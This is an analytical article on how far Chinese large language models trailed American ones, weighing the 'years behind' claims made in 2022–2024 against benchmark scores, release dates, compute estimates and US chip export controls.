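# How far behind were Chinese AI models? The "years behind" estimates of 2022–2024 and the releases of 2025

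## What does it mean to say that one country's AI models are years behind another's?

Between 2022 and 2024, many analysts, company heads and officials put Chinese large language models two or more years behind the best American ones. In 2025, the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released models that matched the test scores of American models released only months earlier. Whether the estimates were wrong depends on what the people who made them were measuring. A gap of "two years" can refer to test scores, the computing power a country's companies can buy, its original research or how good its products are to use, and the gap may differ for each.

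### Models, tests and computing power

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can produce text, such as answers, essays or computer code. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. Developers often do not publish this number, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and rates the figure "likely", a grade between "confident" and "speculative".

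A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level knowledge, while in SWE-bench Verified the model has to fix real bugs reported in open-source software. If the questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score then overstates what the model can do. Evaluators therefore keep some benchmarks private, or "held-out". CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on its own held-out benchmark, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

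A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Some rank by benchmark score, others by the votes of users who compare two answers to the same question. Several organisations also combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines more than 50.

Models also differ in how people can access them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's parameters from a public website and ran the model on its own servers. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet. By the end of 2025 nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight, while the US frontier (the most capable models publicly available at a given date) was closed. For this reason, Epoch AI found that the gap between the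 two countries looked much like the gap between open and closed models, and studies of the open–closed gap are often the closest evidence on the national one.

### The developers and the export controls

The companies below account for most of the models in the dispute.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Access in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT series, o1, o3 | Closed, apart from gpt-oss |
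| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini | Closed, apart from the smaller Gemma models |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Closed |
| xAI | US | Grok | Mostly closed |
| Meta | US | Llama | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mostly open-weight; the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open-weight from Kimi K2 on |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Open-weight |

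Other Chinese companies, among them Baichuan and 01.AI, released some of the country's better models in 2023 and 2024.

All of these developers depend on advanced chips, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's supply of them. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), published on 7 October, announced that exporters would need a licence to sell China certain high-performance computing chips, goods for its supercomputers and equipment for its advanced chip factories. The chip rules took effect on 21 October. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), published on 17 October, announced that the chip rules would also cover processors above a new "performance density" threshold, which closed off workarounds, and sales to foreign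 subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The 2023 package also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and its chip rules took effect on 16 November.

### From a score to a length of time

Scores are in points or per cent, so converting them into months requires release dates. The lag at release is the time between the release of the first US model to score at least as high as a Chinese model and the release of that Chinese model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that tracks open-weight models against closed ones, gives the gap for a model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any rival model reached S or more. It lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 with a score of 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before.

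Time to match is measured in the opposite direction. It is the number of months from a given US model until a Chinese model first scores as high, so it can't be known until that happens.

To see how these quantities differ, suppose that in January 2023 US developers release a model that scores 100, in January 2024 they release another that scores 130, and in July 2024 a Chinese developer releases a model that scores 100.

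| Quantity (invented example) | Value in July 2024 | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Lag at release | 18 months | January 2023, when a US model first scored 100, to July 2024 |
| Gap in points | 30 points | 130 minus 100 |
| Time to match the 100-point US model | 18 months | January 2023 to July 2024 |
| Time to match the 130-point US model | Not yet known, but more than 6 months | January 2024 to a date still to come |

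Someone who hears "18 months behind" may conclude that a Chinese model will score 130 in July 2025, 18 months after the American one did. This forecast assumes that Chinese developers will take as long to match the American score of 130 as they took to match 100, and the July 2024 scores are no evidence of that. A Chinese model might reach 130 in January 2025 or in January 2027. The time to match would then be one year or three, and the lag at release of the July 2024 model would still be 18 months.

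*how far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction between what it calls the "backward-looking" and "forward-looking" gap. For each of a series of score thresholds on a benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model to cross the threshold and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross several of these thresholds, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to cross them, on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. At any given time, open models have yet to reach some thresholds that closed models have crossed, so the post assigns each gap to the release date of the open model that closed it. Averaging the time to match over the newest closed models would include only the gaps that have already closed, which are bound to be short, and would make open models look closer than they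 are.

Companies release models one at a time, so the lag moves in jumps. If the Chinese model in the example had scored 101, the first US model to score at least as high would have been the one from January 2024, and the lag at release would have been six months instead of 18. That one-point difference is well within the error of most benchmark scores. Analysts therefore need a rule for near ties, and their choice of rule affects the estimate. In its comparison of China and the US, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other. For open and closed models between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months when it counted open models that had plausibly caught up, given the uncertainty in the scores, and six months when it required a strictly higher score.

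The gap also depends on where the count starts. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the leading US model was no better. In the invented example, the US leader stood at 100 until January 2024, so this rule gives a gap of six months in July 2024, while the lag at release is 18 months. The 18 months are the age of the oldest US model that the Chinese one equals, and the six months are the time since US developers moved beyond that level. The two numbers are close when a new model takes the lead every few weeks and differ more when one model leads for a long time.

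### Why the leader's speed matters

A lag in months depends on the leader's pace as much as on the follower's. If the leader's score rises steadily, the lag is the gap in points divided by the points the leader gains per month. A model 30 points behind is one year behind a leader that gains 30 points a year and two years behind a leader that gains 15. If US models in the invented example had instead reached 100 in January 2024 and 130 in June 2024, the Chinese model of July 2024 would still be 30 points short of the best, but its lag at release would become six months.

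Leading models have held the lead for very different lengths of time. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. A rival that fell a few points short of GPT-4 in late February 2024 therefore counted as almost a year behind, but the same shortfall against a typical later leader may count as a couple of months. GPT-4 also accounts for the widest gap between the two countries that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, since no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, 14 months after its release.

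A gap in percentage points is also an imperfect measure, because its size depends on the test. In CAISI's evaluation of April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%, but on PortBench they scored 78% and 44%. When a test is easy enough that both models score near the top, their scores can't differ by much. Indexes are designed to correct for the difficulty of the tasks. On the scale that CAISI uses, a 400-point gap means that the stronger model has ten times the odds of solving a task.

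A lag measured in months also depends on the choice of test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only a little over four months older. Naming the matching model, as CAISI does, at least lets readers check the claim.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and gave outside developers access in April 2025, so any lag measured from o3 shifts by four months depending on which date one uses. Release dates also cover only the models that companies choose to release, so the lag between public models may differ from the lag between the models inside the laboratories.

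### What a speaker may mean by "two years"

Officials and chief executives who say that China is two years behind seldom explain the figure. They may mean that the best current Chinese model equals a US model from two years earlier, which anyone can check against scores and release dates. They may instead be predicting that Chinese developers will need two more years to equal the best current US model, which only later releases can confirm or refute. Sometimes they are putting a round number on a general impression of quality, without comparing models by date.

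The two years may instead refer to hardware. Chinese factories may be making the kind of chips that foreign factories made two years earlier, or Chinese companies may be training models with as much computing power as US companies used two years earlier. Such a gap can exist even when the models' scores are close. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, a US model almost 32 months older. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

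## Which analysts said Chinese models were years behind, and what was their evidence?

Few analysts put a number of years on the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then the usual question was whether China would overtake the United States. In 2020 Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published a report titled *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* In January 2022, TNW's *Why China's Communist approach to AI is a blueprint for second place* said it was easy to find military or financial experts who expected China to pull ahead some day. A year after ChatGPT's launch, the *South China Morning Post* reporter Che wrote that China had been competitive with the US from the 2010s and ahead in some areas, such as facial recognition.

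Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, had disputed high estimates of China's abilities for years before his 2023 statements. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported his view that people exaggerated those abilities. In China Leadership Monitor, he called assessments such as Allison and Schmidt's "overly optimistic" about China.

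The closest thing to a numerical estimate from 2022 is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which traces how long other developers took to match GPT-3, published by OpenAI in May 2020. The British laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3, took two years. The Chinese model GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai, came out in August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3, and was "probably better" than GPT-3. These dates put both Meta and the Chinese developers about two years behind OpenAI's release of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities names computing power as the main obstacle for developers who followed OpenAI, and engineering expertise as the next.

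### The *Foreign Affairs* essay of June 2023

In June 2023 the magazine *Foreign Affairs* published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* by Ding, Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University) and Jenny Xiao (a political scientist at Columbia University). Chinese AI researchers had told them that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years" behind the best American ones, and perhaps more. The essay does not name these researchers or say how many there were or which models they were comparing. A few paragraphs later the authors themselves write that China trails by "years, not months".

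Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted to influence American regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned a Senate hearing that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress, and others in the industry had said the same. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese developers were too far behind, and faced too many restrictions of their own, to surge ahead if Washington regulated AI. They cited the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials made policy on inflated estimates of Soviet forces. It made little difference to their argument whether the gap in AI was 18 months or three years, though a gap of three or four months would have weakened it. They also acknowledged that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

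The rest of their evidence concerns the reputation of Chinese models and the obstacles their developers faced, and none of it measures a gap in time.

Their first example is WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed nonprofit, announced in the summer of 2021. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and *Forbes* presented it as a sign of Chinese strength. The essay argues that extra parameters do not make a model better unless data and computing power grow with them, that WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and that the wording of the test questions made some of its results look better than they were. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models that Ding and Xiao had published two months earlier, describes WuDao 2.0 as a package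 that included a text model, an image generator and models that handled both text and images. The text model came in two versions, with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters, and BAAI published no paper that clearly described the full system of 1.75 trillion. The criticism of the parameter count is sound, but it does not establish how far WuDao 2.0 was behind GPT-3, or whether it was behind at all.

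The essay's other example is Ernie Bot, which the search company Baidu presented on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu showed only prerecorded answers at the launch, and people who later gained access reported mistakes in basic mathematics and translation. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an *Asterisk* magazine interview also published in June 2023, Ding added that Ernie Bot fell short on many benchmarks but gave no scores. This evidence covers one company's product in its first three months.

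The essay's one original statistic is that developers built 17 Chinese models with chips from the American company Nvidia and three with Chinese chips. The figures come from Ding and Xiao's sample of 26 models. Their table lists Nvidia chips for 16 models, and their text mentions them for a 17th, Alibaba's PLUG. One of the 17, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, also used Huawei chips. Three models ran on Chinese chips alone, and the study names no chip maker for the other six.

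The count shows that Chinese developers depended on a supplier that Washington could cut off, but not that their models were worse, since OpenAI and Meta also trained on Nvidia chips. Of the 26 models, 22 came out before the first export controls of October 2022. Toner, Xiao and Ding expected the dependence to hold China back, while The China Project's *ChatGPT and China*, published in April 2023, suggested that the American restrictions might end up strengthening Chinese companies.

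The essay also compares China to a slower cyclist who coasts in the leaders' slipstream. It argues that Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research, so if foreign progress slowed, theirs would too. It gives a case of plagiarism as an example. In August 2021 more than 100 Stanford researchers published a long paper on large AI models. Seven months later BAAI released a similar review with almost as many authors, and within weeks a Google researcher found that large sections of the BAAI review were copied from other papers.

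Ding gave a better example of the dependence in the *Asterisk* interview. He said that ChatGPT improved on GPT-3 mainly through a method that OpenAI had introduced with InstructGPT, an earlier model, in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it to produce answers like the preferred ones. He and Xiao saw nothing like it in the 26 Chinese models, though he added that he might have missed a paper because the sample ended in 2022.

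The slipstream argument supports the view that Chinese laboratories were unlikely to take the lead. But a cyclist in a slipstream rides close behind the leader, so the argument does not imply a long gap while laboratories elsewhere kept publishing their methods.

The essay cites Chinese rules in force since January 2023 that require providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and an April 2023 draft that would have required developers to verify the accuracy of their models' output and training data. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The essay concludes that such rules could prove "a real impediment". *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, a South China Morning Post opinion column from the same year, made a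 similar argument.

Ding was more cautious in the interview. He expected the government to soften the draft's training-data rules, but thought the duty to keep politically sensitive content out of public chatbots would last and push companies towards products for businesses.

The evidence partly supported the regulatory argument. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, from the German China research institute MERICS, blames heavy state requirements for the late start of Chinese models. The public got the first eight approved models only in August 2023, though the list later grew to 117. The newsletter ChinaTalk tested several chatbots and found a noticeable trade-off between content control and the ability to answer open-ended questions. It judged that the best Chinese models trailed "close behind ChatGPT" on questions that did not trigger censorship.

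### The data in Ding and Xiao's study

In April 2023, Ding and Xiao wrote in a study of 26 models that the performance of the top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best in the West. In June, they and Toner wrote in an essay that the gap was years, although the essay's only systematic data came from that study.

They had used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, reasoning that larger models usually perform better. The essay rejects this kind of comparison in its criticism of WuDao 2.0. They had also looked at English-language benchmarks, where some Chinese models had done well. In July 2021, for example, an English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a new record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

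The models in the study date from 2020 to 2022, so it could not show how Chinese models compared with GPT-4. This may explain why two of its authors were more pessimistic about China in June, although the essay does not discuss the change. The sample also only loosely matches a claim about language models. At least 11 of the 26 models work with images or video, and one of the 26, ConSERT, has 345 million parameters and took a few minutes to train on a single chip.

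Ding drew on this work for an estimate in the *Asterisk* interview. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Chinese models were closer to one year behind than to five or ten, and said that Chinese laboratories had produced models as capable as GPT-3 on various benchmarks "about one and a half to two years later". The study lists release dates, parameters and computing power, so readers can roughly check his estimate. The table below compares five of its models with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days to train. One petaFLOP/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

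| Model | Main developer | Release | Parameters | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 207 billion | 0.2 | 11 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 1.1 | 17 |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | October 2021 | 10 trillion | 0.02 | 17 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion | 1.0 | 19 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 billion | 0.15 | 27 |

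Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the two that took about as much computing power as GPT-3, appeared 17 and 19 months after it, which fits the lower end of Ding's range. PanGu-α appeared 11 months after GPT-3 and had more parameters, but Huawei's team stopped training it early, at about a fifth of GPT-3's computing power. A parameter count may mean little. Alibaba trained the 10 trillion parameters of M6-10T with about one-fiftieth of GPT-3's computing power, using a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on any one input.

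The compute figures are rough. The figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is Baidu's own estimate, quoted in the study's text, but the study's table lists about a seventh as much. For GLM-130B, Ding and Xiao list 4.6 × 10²² operations, but Rethink Priorities counts it among models that took at least 10²³. The release dates are more certain, so Ding's figure is a reasonable estimate of the time to match GPT-3.

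The estimate applies only to GPT-3, though. The Chinese models it is based on were about 18 months old by June 2023, when the question in Washington was about GPT-4 and its successors. The figure is also lower than the "at least two or three years" that the essay reported from its interviews in the same month.

### Later repetitions of the estimate

Ding repeated the essay's conclusion in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his written testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023 (Ding, 2023). He quotes the sentence that China trails by "years, not months" and attributes the gap to reliance on Western laboratories for new approaches, limits on free speech, and shortages of high-quality Chinese-language data and chips. The testimony contains no new measurement of the gap between models. He advised the senators to keep calm and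 avoid overhyping China, because the American lead "should endure".

Most of Ding's testimony is about a different weakness, China's capacity to spread innovations through its economy, which he calls diffusion. He distinguishes this from the capacity to produce innovations. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking, by which of the two capacities they measure, then averaged each country's ranks in each group.

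| Average rank in the 2020 index (lower is better) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 |

He adds that American firms adopted cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate in 2018. He also counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China for 2020 and 2021. (In the *Asterisk* interview he had recalled about 400 and 100.) These numbers support his view that Chinese businesses would be slow to put AI to use. But they predate ChatGPT, and a country that ranks 47th for diffusion can still have a company whose model scores near the top.

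*The Economist* also put the gap at "two or three years" in 2023. In February 2024 the *New York Times* reported Xiao's estimate that China was two to three years behind in generative AI. By then she was a partner at Leonis Capital, an investment firm focused on AI companies. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, she said that the models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good", and that many companies therefore adapted Western ones.

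The newspaper's main example was the start-up 01.AI, whose model had reached the top of a leaderboard of open models in November 2023 and used some technology from Meta's Llama. This is good evidence that Chinese companies borrowed, but weaker evidence that they were two to three years behind, because a company that builds on a recent American open model also inherits much of its ability. Xiao seems to have been judging what Chinese developers could make without help, which is a stricter test than the quality of the models they offered.

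In the same article, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers gave a lower figure, putting China "at least a year" behind, and thought it might be falling further back. Xiao's estimate of two to three years was thus high even among the people the newspaper quoted. She and Ding also co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay with a third person, so her estimate and his testimony add little independent support to the essay.

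### Analysts and researchers who saw a smaller gap

Some Chinese researchers spoke on the record in the weeks before the essay appeared. *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023), an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, quoted Qiu Xipeng, who led development of Fudan University's model Moss. Qiu said that Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT as chatbots but worse as productivity tools, and that they would not reach the same level "for months".

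The article also gives an estimate that Chinese models were one to two generations behind OpenAI. This is hard to convert to time because GPT-4 came out four months after ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, but almost three years after GPT-3. "One to two generations" could therefore mean a few months or the essay's figure, depending on how one counts.

The most direct challenge came in late 2023 from *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, by L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, and Irene Zhang, one of the newsletter's editors. They set out to check the claim of "years, not months", which they thought nobody had yet examined by using the models. Between 2 and 15 November, they gave the same tasks to GPT-4 and three Chinese models: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, and ChatGLM2, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. They used two prompts for each of five kinds of office work: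 editing English, brainstorming, summarising, writing in Chinese and finding information online.

GPT-4 was clearly better at editing English. It cut a Beijing hospital's introduction to about half its length, and only its version of a law school's advertisement was usable without further changes. In the other four kinds of task, L-Squared and Zhang saw no large difference between GPT-4 and Kimi. Kimi summarised a transcript of more than 9,000 English words and answered questions about its middle, and it could accept inputs eight times as long as those accepted by the version of GPT-4 they compared it with. Eight months after GPT-4's release, they concluded that the gap was "not that big" for typical office tasks and doubted that Chinese models were years behind.

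The other two Chinese models did much worse. ERNIE 4.0 summarised an interview about development in Kenya as a comparison of northern and southern Tasmania. ChatGLM2 refused to summarise an article from the Communist Party's theory journal, and it would not edit the hospital text until the testers removed a mention of the Cultural Revolution. Kimi also refused four questions about Taiwan. These failures fit the essay's claims about Ernie Bot and censorship, so the case against the essay rests on Kimi, which the public could not use without applying for access until 16 November.

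L-Squared and Zhang called their own method "far from rigorous" and noted that GPT-4 led Kimi by 17 points on SuperCLUE, a Chinese leaderboard whose methods they also distrusted. Their ten everyday prompts were an easy test, and they did not run GPT-3.5 on them, so the results cannot show whether Kimi was close to GPT-4 or the tasks were too simple to separate the models. Their comparison is still better documented than the essay's figure, because they described the tasks, named the models and gave subscribers the prompts and outputs.

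In December 2023 Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University, said that the best Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and that the gap to GPT-4 was narrowing. The *Global Times* reported this from its own annual conference in *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023). The paper is state-run and has an interest in good news about Chinese technology, but Dou's claim implies a lag of up to 13 months, counted from the launch of ChatGPT. That is close to the "at least a year" that industry insiders gave the *New York Times* two months later. Both estimates are closer than the essay's figure to the lag that Epoch AI has since measured for the period from 2023, which ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven.

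Other writers accepted that Chinese language models were behind but questioned how much this showed about China's position in AI overall. *ChatGPT makes it look like US is ahead of China*, a column in the Indian online newspaper ThePrint, conceded that Chinese companies were struggling to imitate ChatGPT but argued that they were still pushing ahead with AI in cars, manufacturing and health care, and that the wider race remained open.

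## What did company heads and officials say, and about what?

Company heads and officials also estimated the gap in 2023 and 2024, usually in a sentence or two of an interview or speech. Some ran companies that developed the models, and one ran the department that wrote the chip rules, so they had better access to the facts than most analysts, but also more to gain or lose from the answer. Their estimates range from two months to three years, partly because they were comparing different things.

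### Joe Tsai of Alibaba

Joe Tsai, the co-founder and chairman of Alibaba, gave his estimate on a podcast hosted by Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which published the episode on 3 April 2024. Le (2024), in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, quoted Tsai as saying that Chinese technology companies were "possibly two years behind" the top American ones. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Chief Says China AI 2 Years Behind US* (2024), a newsletter issue with longer extracts from the interview, quoted him as saying "probably two years behind the top models". "Probably" is more confident than "possibly", and both headlines omitted the hedge.

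In the longer extracts, Tsai is clearly talking about language models. He had just said that China was behind and that OpenAI had leapt ahead of everybody else, so "we" probably meant China and not Alibaba alone. His estimate can therefore be compared with test scores. If he meant that the best Chinese model of April 2024 only equalled an American model from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, the estimate was too high. A month after the podcast, a Chinese model passed GPT-4, then 14 months old, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He may instead have meant the time China would need to match the newest American models. This second reading fits better with his remark that the lag could last a long time because everybody else was "running very fast as well".

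Tsai also talked about the American chip controls. Le's article links them to the lag, but the longer extracts connect the two less closely. Tsai said the controls had "definitely affected" Alibaba, and the damage he described was to its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies and could no longer offer them the most advanced services. He expected this to last for the short run and probably the medium run, until China could make its own high-end chips. He thought developers had enough chips in stock to keep training models for the next year or 18 months.

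The controls could explain only part of a two-year lag. The first chip rules took effect on 21 October 2022, less than 18 months before the podcast. Even if Chinese developers had made no progress after that date, the controls would have added less than 18 months to the lag, so at least six months of it would have had another cause.

### Eric Schmidt's two positions

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, co-wrote the 2020 report on whether China was beating the United States to AI supremacy. A few years later, just back from his first trip to China in three years, he told TIME that the country was "two to three years behind" the United States. The interview must date from after GPT-4's release in March 2023, since he mentions using it, and before India's general election in spring 2024, which he discusses as still to come.

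TIME had asked Schmidt about "AI capabilities" in general. He named no model or company in his answer and did not explain what he had seen on the trip. He went straight on to surveillance and freedom of expression, so by "these technologies" he may have meant much more than language models.

He repeated the estimate in a Bloomberg interview at a Washington conference of the Special Competition Studies Project, a policy group, probably in May 2024. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, a page on a site that collects interview quotations, quotes him as putting the American lead at "two or three years probably". He called this an eternity in his world and expected the lead to continue for a while.

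In November 2024, while promoting a new book, Schmidt told Bloomberg that he had been wrong. The same website's *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying that a meeting, not identified in the extract, had convinced him that China was two to two and a half years behind. But in the couple of weeks before he spoke, he said, Chinese companies had released language models that rivalled the best American ones, which he "never thought would be possible". One was Qwen, from Tsai's company. The transcript spells the other "Hongyong", probably a mishearing of Hunyuan, Tencent's model family. He thought China had "caught up or they're very close behind".

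Schmidt went further at a Harvard forum the same month. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported that he now saw the United States falling behind China, though he had said at the same forum in October 2023 that it was leading. He told the moderator, Graham Allison, his co-author from 2020, that the successor to his book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area". He credited China's subsidies, engineers and electricity supply. He said American planners had known they could not contain software but had expected to hold China back by limiting its hardware, and "it worked for a while". The newspaper summarised him as saying that Chinese companies had matched American hardware, but it quoted him as saying only that they "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off".

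Schmidt gave no scores for either position. He based the first on a visit and a meeting, and the second on a few weeks of releases. Neither matches the gap of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has since measured. His most accurate description was "very close behind." He praised Qwen and Hunyuan in November 2024, two months before the release of DeepSeek-R1, the first open-weight model to match OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmark thresholds. Qwen and Hunyuan had therefore probably not caught up by then, and the scores gave little support to the claim that China was ahead.

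### Gina Raimondo: chips or models?

Gina Raimondo was US commerce secretary from 2021 to January 2025, and her department includes BIS, which administers the chip controls. On 2 December 2023 she told the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, "We're a couple of years ahead of China." She said the United States could not let China catch up and would therefore deny it America's most advanced technology. She then specified that she meant supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) quotes the passage at length.

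Raimondo's remark could be taken in more than one way. In the Bloomberg report *'We cannot let China get these chips'*, Martin (2023) treated the speech as one about semiconductors, and most of it was. Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get under the limits, she would control the new one "the very next day". She also wanted Japan and Germany to stop selling China components for the machines that make the most advanced chips. But a news report reposted on a local blog, in Mesazona's *US Commerce Chief Gina Raimondo Warns against China 'Threat'* (2023), quotes her as saying that America led the world in artificial intelligence and in advanced semiconductor design, naming the two separately.

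The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, a commentary on the speech, discussed the remark in relation to AI models. It raised the concern that blocking technology flows with China would also cut small American companies off from Chinese researchers' open-weight models. It described this as a minor concern at the time because the best open-weight models, Mistral and Llama 2, were Western.

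Raimondo was most likely giving one round number for the whole industry and thinking mainly of chips. She did not compare any models, so her remark is poor evidence that Chinese language models were two years behind.

Raimondo came closer to discussing models in a speech on chip manufacturing on 26 February 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, *Secretary Raimondo*, 2024). According to Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, she said that training a single large language model takes tens of thousands of leading-edge chips. The magazine's account also describes the United States as leading in chip design and the development of large language models, but gives no figure in years. She worried that the country did not make the chips itself.

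Her other well-known remark was only about a chip. In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, the Chinese company Huawei introduced a smartphone with an advanced processor made in China. Lesley Stahl asked her about it on CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2024. Raimondo replied that the phone showed the controls were working, because the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States", according to CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024). When Stahl asked whether by "we" she meant Taiwan, where manufacturers make 90% of the most advanced chips, Raimondo answered, "Fair."

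Bloomberg's *Raimondo Says Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024) adds that Huawei's was a 7-nanometre chip, generations more advanced than the level at which Washington had hoped to stop China. (A smaller number of nanometres means a newer manufacturing process.) The chip could therefore be years behind the world's best and still more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. Neither comparison shows how good Chinese language models were, because Chinese developers were training many of them on Nvidia chips.

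### Robin Li's two months

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, gave a far smaller figure than Tsai or Schmidt. In spring 2023 he suggested that Ernie Bot trailed ChatGPT by "maybe two months at most", according to The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?*, from early April. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot three and a half months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so even an exact copy of the original would have been more than two months behind. Li may have been comparing Ernie Bot with a later, improved version. The article also describes a detailed user test on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The tester gave Ernie Bot 65 points out of 100 and GPT-4 90, and thought Ernie's mathematics was perhaps better than GPT-3.5's.

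In a speech to his staff on 4 May 2023, which Tencent's *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023) reproduces in Chinese, Li complained that people had taken the remark somewhat out of context. He had gone on to say that the two months were not the point, and that what mattered was how long Baidu would need to catch up, which might happen soon or never.

Li also told his staff why money and chips would not be enough. He cited an estimate that the United States had 34% of the world's computing power and China 33%, and argued that a company can buy computing power but has to build its own ability to innovate. The estimate covers computing in general, so it is weak evidence about the advanced chips that the controls targeted. About a decade before the speech, Baidu had bid for the team of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his doctoral students, one of them Ilya Sutskever. Li said Google won by offering over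 $40 million more, but it did not build ChatGPT either, because Sutskever left to help found OpenAI. Li was speaking about seven months after the first chip controls, and he saw talent and organisation as the hard part. Eleven months later, after Washington had tightened the rules, Tsai spent much of his answer on chips.

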